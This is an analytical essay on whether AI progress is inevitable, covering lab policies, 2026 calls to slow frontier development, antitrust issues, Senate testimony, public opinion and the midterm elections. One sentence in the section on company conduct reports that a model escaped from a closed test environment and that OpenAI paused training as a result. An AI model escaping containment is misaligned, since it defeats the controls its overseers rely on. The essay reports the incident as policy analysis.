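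In the email, Altman goes straight from claiming that AI will be built anyway to proposing a new competitor. He promised to support regulation, but didn't consider whether Google might agree to go more slowly if others stayed out. Several of his colleagues later thought they could do better than OpenAI, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and launched his own company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), that July. He said he would have preferred a pause but didn't think one was realistic. By then, the argument for keeping AI out of one company's hands had helped to produce OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

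This is evidence against treating the number of competitors as fixed. A founder who enters a race to make it safer gives the next founder, who doubts his judgement, the same reason to enter. The founders could still have been right about Google, which would have kept developing AI without them.

Anthropic gives its own version of the claim in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. The company calls its position a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Like each of the five labs in the example, Anthropic would prefer a different joint outcome but takes the others' conduct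 as given when it decides what to do.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay on understanding how AI models work internally, Amodei described AI progress as inexorable but said people could still change the order in which things are built and how society adopts them. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. This position accepts the arrival and pace claims but rejects the form and futility claims. It also leaves out the option of slowing down, which was the subject of his essay seventeen months later.

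In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". A few paragraphs later he warned against believing that doom is inevitable, calling it "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He described only the belief in doom as self-fulfilling, although the belief that powerful AI is inevitable might be self-fulfilling too.

### Anthropic's policy on pausing alone

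Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable. In the original version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026. The revised policy says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could be less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

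This puts the replaceability argument into company policy. Anthropic left itself some room to delay alone, mainly if it was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The reasoning is sound if the others would carry on. But a rival reading the policy learns that Anthropic will probably keep going as long as its rivals do, and a rival with a similar policy will keep going for the same reason. If other labs had believed and copied the 2023 commitment, each lab would have had some reason to expect the rest to hold back. Few had copied it in a binding form by 2026, which is part of Anthropic's case for giving it up.

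### The calls for a slower pace

The companies' public position changed over the following summer. In June the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on AI and society, called for the world to have the option of pausing AI development. The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on aviation safety. Models would have to pass outside tests for four kinds of risk, and the government could block any that failed. Amodei wasn't yet asking anyone to slow down. He thought more aggressive measures might become necessary if AI systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

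On 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, the OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Reported signature counts differ because people kept signing. A copy of the statement's own list from the first day shows 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Fortune reported more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

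The statement asked for the ability to slow down but did not say that it was time to do so. Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, which called for a slower pace and proposed three steps. Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators, who would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

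Rivals responded within a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted, "Dario is right." President Trump soon rejected a slowdown.

Anthropic made its promise about inspection alone, and OpenAI matched it, but the limits on speed were to apply to everybody or nobody. Amodei's stated reason was that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". His essay kept the claim that one company's restraint achieves little, but drew from it the new conclusion that the companies should restrain themselves together.

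### When the law allows only separate decisions

A joint decision to slow down may be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. In the example of the five labs, the law might let each lab close but forbid a joint decision to close, which is the only decision that gains three years. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Constantin notes that the European Union couldn't grant an equivalent, since it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

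Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who might get worse products for their money. Several executives saying they agree with one another doesn't prove they made a pact, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even informal talks.

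Others doubt that the companies need a waiver. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". A law that limited every company's speed would also avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. The problem is therefore a good reason for companies to ask for legislation, but a weaker reason to say that nothing can be done.

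### What the companies did

OpenAI stopped work more than once in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in in July forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Another pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a model escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI gave those dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which also describes the tighter controls it put in place when work resumed.

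These pauses were sacrifices by the industry's standards, but they were short, and at least two of them followed a failure at OpenAI itself. Pausing to fix a dangerous problem is responsible, but it doesn't mean a company has decided to build less.

Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Amodei had named METR as a possible embedded evaluator. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small METR team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

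The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but it also means competition limits how much outsiders can learn about a company that has promised them access.

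ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's words in its headline. The contrast is fair, though it doesn't prove bad faith. Amodei had given this acceleration as one of his reasons for wanting a slower pace, and a company whose researchers use better AI each month will speed up unless somebody acts to prevent it. But calling for a slowdown clearly hadn't produced one. A lab working at double its old speed would have to pause for half the year to make only as much progress as before.

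Amodei's announcement on 30 November was more substantial. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he writes that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He says that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that the delay didn't follow any incident. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

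At the same time, the company moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). That rule directly delays the process that METR thought was responsible for most of the acceleration, though two weeks is a small part of the time between models.

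The delay applies to one stage of one unreleased model, though some reports made it sound like a general halt. Anthropic went on selling its existing models, including one it had released that same month. Still, this is the clearest case so far of a frontier lab slowing down by choice, without an incident to force it. It also fits poorly with the replaceability argument, because Anthropic delayed even though its rivals were only months behind and hadn't promised to wait. It is too early to tell whether they will use the six weeks to gain ground, follow Anthropic's example, or do neither.

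### The charge of self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf argued against Amodei. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone, and the company could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. If all the labs slowed by the same amount, they would stay in the same order, with Anthropic in front.

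Karpf also expected embedded evaluators to lose their independence. Bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cited, work inside banks because the law requires it, and their work can lead to heavy fines. Evaluators who need an AI company's permission to be there, and who earn a fraction of what its engineers do, will be tempted to apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compared the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, whose frauds the firm failed to expose.

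METR's report is some evidence that its evaluators weren't captured, because they published an estimate that produced embarrassing headlines for Anthropic, which captured evaluators would probably have avoided. But Anthropic controlled what they could disclose, so Karpf's worry about the lack of legal force remains. Amodei's November essay partly answers this worry by asking for compulsory tests, carried out by government agencies or organisations they license. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would be unlikely to ask for either.

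Some signatories of the July statement resent the suspicion. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed it, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because believing things are this serious would be disturbing. This fairly answers the charge of dishonesty, but Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says. Karpf objects that good intentions shift towards a company's interests without anyone having to lie, and O'Callahan can't settle that by vouching for the people he knows.

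The same complaint applies to the replaceability argument. If the argument is right, the profitable course is also the responsible one, so a company has a reason to accept it on weaker evidence than it would demand of an argument for closing. Investors may also reward some kinds of restraint. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news could have moved the price, but the rise makes it harder to argue that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

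### Beliefs, incidents or incentives

Amodei still thinks that stopping AI is infeasible, so a change of belief about inevitability explains little of what happened in 2026. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did change his mind about how dangerous the next few years will be and how much a lab could do with extra time. He still accepts the claim that someone else will build it, but no longer treats it as a reason for each lab to go as fast as its rivals.

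Incidents explain the timing better. Axios reports that Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." Amodei gave the same incident as one of his two reasons in September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the executives' agreement followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning. But growing capability had begun to change minds before the break-in made the danger easier to see. In June, the Anthropic Institute asked for an option to pause, and Amodei's essay that month responded to what Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted in April, had shown about AI's ability to attack computer systems.

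Commercial incentives can't explain the timing of the change, because they favoured speed both before and after it. Huamani and Chan point out that labs could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that competition had driven much of their progress and two of them were heading for record share sales. OpenAI did say it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety work. Other incentives may have shifted over the summer. A lab has reason to fear lawsuits and strict laws after a serious accident, and resignations when its staff are signing petitions.

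Incentives better explain how little the companies gave up. They asked for rules that would also bind their competitors, and their own pauses lasted days or weeks. Incidents and rapid progress probably persuaded the labs' leaders that they needed more time, while competition determined how much of it they were willing to take alone. This explanation relies heavily on the leaders' own descriptions of their motives, which they had good reason to make attractive. Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative, particularly if its safety work is behind schedule and a rival has just released a better model.

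## How belief in inevitability affects legislators and the public

A legislature can make every AI company in its country slow down at once, which no company can do alone. But legislators have little reason to try if they think nobody can slow AI, and voters who think the same have little reason to ask them to.

### Six Senate hearings

For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, which a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She used thematic coding, which groups passages that express the same idea. Industry witnesses often said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve the nation by building it. Senators then repeated these ideas.

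Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, gave the clearest example of the second idea in July 2023, when he said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of that day's three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter four months earlier asking for a pause. Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. This is an odd reason for a senator to give, because Congress can write rules and pay people to enforce them. He was predicting the behavior of companies and his own colleagues, which he could influence more than most people could.

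Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that Congress would not slow AI or "meaningfully shape" it. She is right that he didn't expect Congress to slow it. But that September, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. So he accepted something like the pace claim but not the futility claim.

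It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle." NVIDIA's William Dally used the same metaphor two hearings later, so Booker didn't get it from Dally's testimony, though he may have picked it up from the industry elsewhere. In other cases Leach has to infer a belief in inevitability. Sam Altman never said that AI was inevitable, but he told the senators that OpenAI could either give people time to come to grips with the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once, which left out the option of not building it.

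The study gives the number of witnesses as 21 in the methods section and appendix, but as 16 in the results section, where ten are identified as industry representatives. Ten is 63% of 16 but just under half of 21, so Leach's statement that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry has less support if there were 21.

Thematic coding can show that people used a claim, but not that the claim changed a vote. A senator who already opposed regulation might say AI is unstoppable because it sounds better than saying he doesn't want to regulate it. To find out whether the claim influenced senators, a researcher would need to know what they thought before they heard it, or compare them with similar senators who hadn't heard it.

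Leach also notices a contradiction in the testimony. Industry witnesses presented AI as inevitable, but also as so fragile that strict rules might stop its progress. They could have reconciled these claims by saying that AI will be developed somewhere whatever Congress does, and that strict rules would only ensure that China develops it first.

### Giving up rules in order to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race and can restore them once it has won. Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same year, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that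 state laws on AI might undermine national security.

The claim that one country's rules would make it lose the AI race conflicts with the stronger claim that nobody can slow AI. If rules had no effect on the pace of development, they couldn't cause a country to lose.

Abiri doesn't dispute that there is a race. He asks whether deregulation would make a country safer if there is one, and identifies three assumptions behind the idea that it would:

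- A faster country gains a lead that lasts.
- Regulation slows innovation a lot.
- The security gained from the lead is worth more than the security lost by removing the rules.

He disputes the first assumption by citing a measured gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. In response to the third, he argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons harder to control, and would later encourage companies to deploy AGI that nobody can control.

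His case against the second assumption is the weakest, because much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. He writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", which gives them too much credit. But even if regulation slows development, giving it up can still be a mistake. If the United States were six months ahead of China and a testing rule delayed each release by one month without slowing work on later models, the lead would fall to five months and stay there. A rule that slowed all American development by 10% would keep shrinking the lead, but China would still need five years to catch up at its old pace.

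Abiri's argument is more useful to people who want safety rules than to people who want a slowdown. He tries to show that good rules needn't slow companies down much, which doesn't help the case for slowing them down on purpose. Supporters of a slowdown have to rely on his other two points, that leads don't last and that speed is dangerous.

He finds a similar pattern in China. In July 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to make companies get a licence before launching any generative AI service, though it kept security assessments and strict rules on content. He admits that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials don't debate such changes in public.

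### The Action Plan and the state laws

President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. He said its requirements would "threaten American technological leadership", and ordered a plan to sustain the country's dominance in AI. The resulting AI Action Plan, published that July, aimed to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

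The attempt to stop states from regulating AI was less successful. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year, Republicans dropped a similar provision from the annual defence bill. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI* (Smith, 2025) reports that Trump and his AI adviser David Sacks also "quietly scaled back" an executive order against state laws.

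States continued to pass AI laws. Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #170* (2026) how Illinois adopted a variation on earlier laws in California and New York and added a requirement for outside audits. Members of Congress in both parties had heard for years that regulation would hand the race to China, but most still wouldn't stop the states from regulating. That counts against the idea that race language reliably persuades legislators. It was more effective at discouraging new federal rules, because Congress can avoid those by doing nothing, while taking powers away from the states requires a vote.

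### Why Trump rejected a slowdown

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, reporters asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that "whoever wins AI wins." Over the next two weeks he gave several other reasons not to slow down, and each needs a different answer.

| Possible reason | What Trump said | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will come anyway | AI is "going to happen" (2024) | Cases in which governments have slowed a technology |
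| The United States must win | "Whoever wins AI wins" | A verified agreement that also binds China |
| The danger isn't real | "The whole thing is a hoax" | Tests and accidents that show the danger |
| AI makes the country rich | Data centres "make states wealthy" | Evidence that a slower pace would cost little |

Trump made the inevitability claim in a 2024 interview with the YouTuber Logan Paul, which Smith quotes. He called AI dangerous and said that, if it was going to happen, "we have to take the lead over China." He was using AI's arrival as a reason to race. In September 2026 he seems to have made no such argument. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, he complained that people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to "stop our progress", which makes sense only if AI can be slowed down. *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes a social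 media post in which he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He would be unlikely to say this if he thought AI was beyond anyone's control.

Trump relied mainly on the wish to win and on disbelief in the risk. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he told a conference audience, during a phone call with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that robots would not be taking over. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had dismissed fears of human extinction two days before Amodei's essay appeared, so his disbelief wasn't just a response to it.

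Assurance that a rival will be careful also does less to slow a race when a country doesn't believe in the danger. In the RAND model of a race, a country that sees no shared danger will hurry even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. A president who thought the risk was a hoax would therefore need to believe in the danger before even a perfect system for inspecting Chinese data centres could persuade him to slow down.

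Money may have mattered as much as either reason. An administration official told Smith that Trump became more interested in AI when he saw that the companies could invest far more than a car company would promise. The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'* (2026) reports that Trump described data centres as "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years" in the call with Huang.

Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, told the companies that they could slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", Garekar reports. He is right that a company can pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, but he didn't address the concern that its rivals might use the pause to overtake it.

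Trump's public reasons may not be his real ones, and they have changed over time. Two months before he announced joint guardrails with China, he said he would "rather not integrate" the two countries' efforts. An argument that addresses his wish to win seems more likely to persuade him than one about technological determinism. Other Republican leaders may be easier to persuade. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, shared Trump's worry about losing the lead to China but told reporters that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away" (Superville and Tang).

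### Coming to like what one expects

Belief in inevitability could also affect what people want. Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge an outcome more favourably because they expect it, a tendency known as rationalisation.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested this in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. They gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each copy contained a forecast from experts with a supposedly excellent record. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore to a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's election would be, on a scale from 1 to 9.

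Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, and a Bush presidency as less desirable when his victory seemed less likely. Democrats also rated a Gore presidency as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose. They rated a Bush presidency as slightly more desirable when he seemed likely to win, but that result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The article also gives a test statistic of 16.83 for this result, which doesn't match the p-value, so one of them is probably a misprint. People who supported neither party showed no clear change.

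In the second study, 203 Stanford students each read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a large or small tuition increase, or a large or small cut, over the next three years. They rated the change's desirability from 1 to 15. Students disliked a large increase less when it seemed more likely, and were less keen on a large cut when it seemed less likely. Their views of small changes didn't depend on the odds. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalise only outcomes that matter to them.

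In both studies, the forecast affected people's opinions much less than their existing interests did. Students still greatly preferred cuts to increases, and Republicans still preferred Bush. The stated odds also had a limited effect on belief. A separate group of 183 students rated how likely the tuition change was on a nine-point scale. Those who had read that the chance was 20% gave an average rating of 4.26, and those who had read that it was 80% gave an average of 6.00.

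Kristin Laurin extended this research to real events in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). She ran three field studies and preregistered one, recording its plan in advance. San Franciscans rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days after it took effect than in the days before. People in Ontario did the same with a smoking ban, as did Americans with Donald Trump's presidency after his inauguration in January 2017.

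If the same is true of AI, people will become somewhat more favourable to it when they hear that it is inevitable, and more favourable still once it arrives in their workplace. The second effect may be more important, because a company could gain acceptance by releasing a product before the public has decided whether it wants one.

There are several reasons to expect a weaker effect for AI. People know when an election or a smoking ban will happen and roughly what it will involve, whereas superintelligence has no date, experts disagree about whether it is coming, and many people have never thought about it. The studies also measured whether people liked an outcome, not whether they would try to prevent it. Laurin found that attitudes towards Trump softened in 2017, but his party still lost the House of Representatives the following year.

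People can also react in the opposite way, with what psychologists call reactance, in which they resent a restriction and value the threatened freedom more. Experiments suggest that people tend to accept a restriction that seems final and resist one they might still avoid. If that is true of AI, the difference between "very likely" and "inevitable" matters. Telling people that AI will probably take their jobs might provoke them to oppose it, while telling them that nothing can prevent it might make them resigned.

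Rationalisation would also work in favour of a slowdown. The same research suggests that if people came to expect governments to slow AI down, some opponents of a slowdown would begin to see its advantages.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Americans have heard for years that AI is coming whether they like it or not, but this hasn't made most of them want it sooner. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, asked about 3,100 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose faster development. A large majority in the same survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries,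 so many people evidently want to lead the race without giving up regulation.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so it has an interest in this result, and it is easy to agree with "proven safe" when the question mentions no downside. The Gallup question is fairer because it states the downside of each option.

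Both surveys came before the Hugging Face break-in and the resignations of 2026, so they don't reflect any effect of those events on opinion. These questions also measured what people want, not whether they think slowing AI is possible, and someone who answers "more slowly" may be quite sure that it won't happen. The surveys therefore count against the idea that the inevitability narrative has made the public enthusiastic, but not against the idea that it has made people resigned to AI progress.

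A better survey would ask the same people whether governments can slow AI and whether they should. It could first tell a random half that experts consider AI unstoppable, as Kay and colleagues varied their election forecasts. If that half wanted a slowdown as much as the other half but were less willing to vote for one or write to a legislator, the claim would be discouraging action without changing preferences.

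### Data centres and the midterm elections

Claims that AI progress is inevitable have not stopped communities across the United States from trying to keep out data centres, which they blame for the loss of farmland, strain on water supplies and higher electricity bills. Superville and Tang report that in 2026 both Republicans and Democrats were distancing themselves from data centres, even though Trump continued to support them.

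This resistance doesn't show that the residents reject inevitability claims. A farmer can believe that superintelligence is certain to come and still not want a data centre next to his well. One town's refusal may achieve little, because the company can build in the next county, just as a rival can take over the work of a lab that closes. But if enough towns refuse, companies will run short of sites with cheap land and power, and all of them will have to build more slowly. That could slow AI down even if the local opponents disagree about AI and don't intend to slow it.

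Before the elections, it was unclear whether opposition to AI would win votes. Smith reported in December 2025 that one Republican operative was already looking for a presidential candidate to run against AI in 2028. His colleague Reed Albergotti was sceptical, because Democrats had gained little from campaigning against technology companies a decade earlier and people use technology every day even if they dislike it. In September 2026 Barack Obama urged Democrats to make AI a campaign issue and offer plans on safety, children and lost jobs. He assumed that AI was coming and that politicians could still decide how it would affect people.

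Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures, so the result wasn't a vote on slowing AI down. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favoured AI safety did well. Those results should make legislators less afraid to regulate, whatever they believe about inevitability.

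Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the elections. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they will need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.
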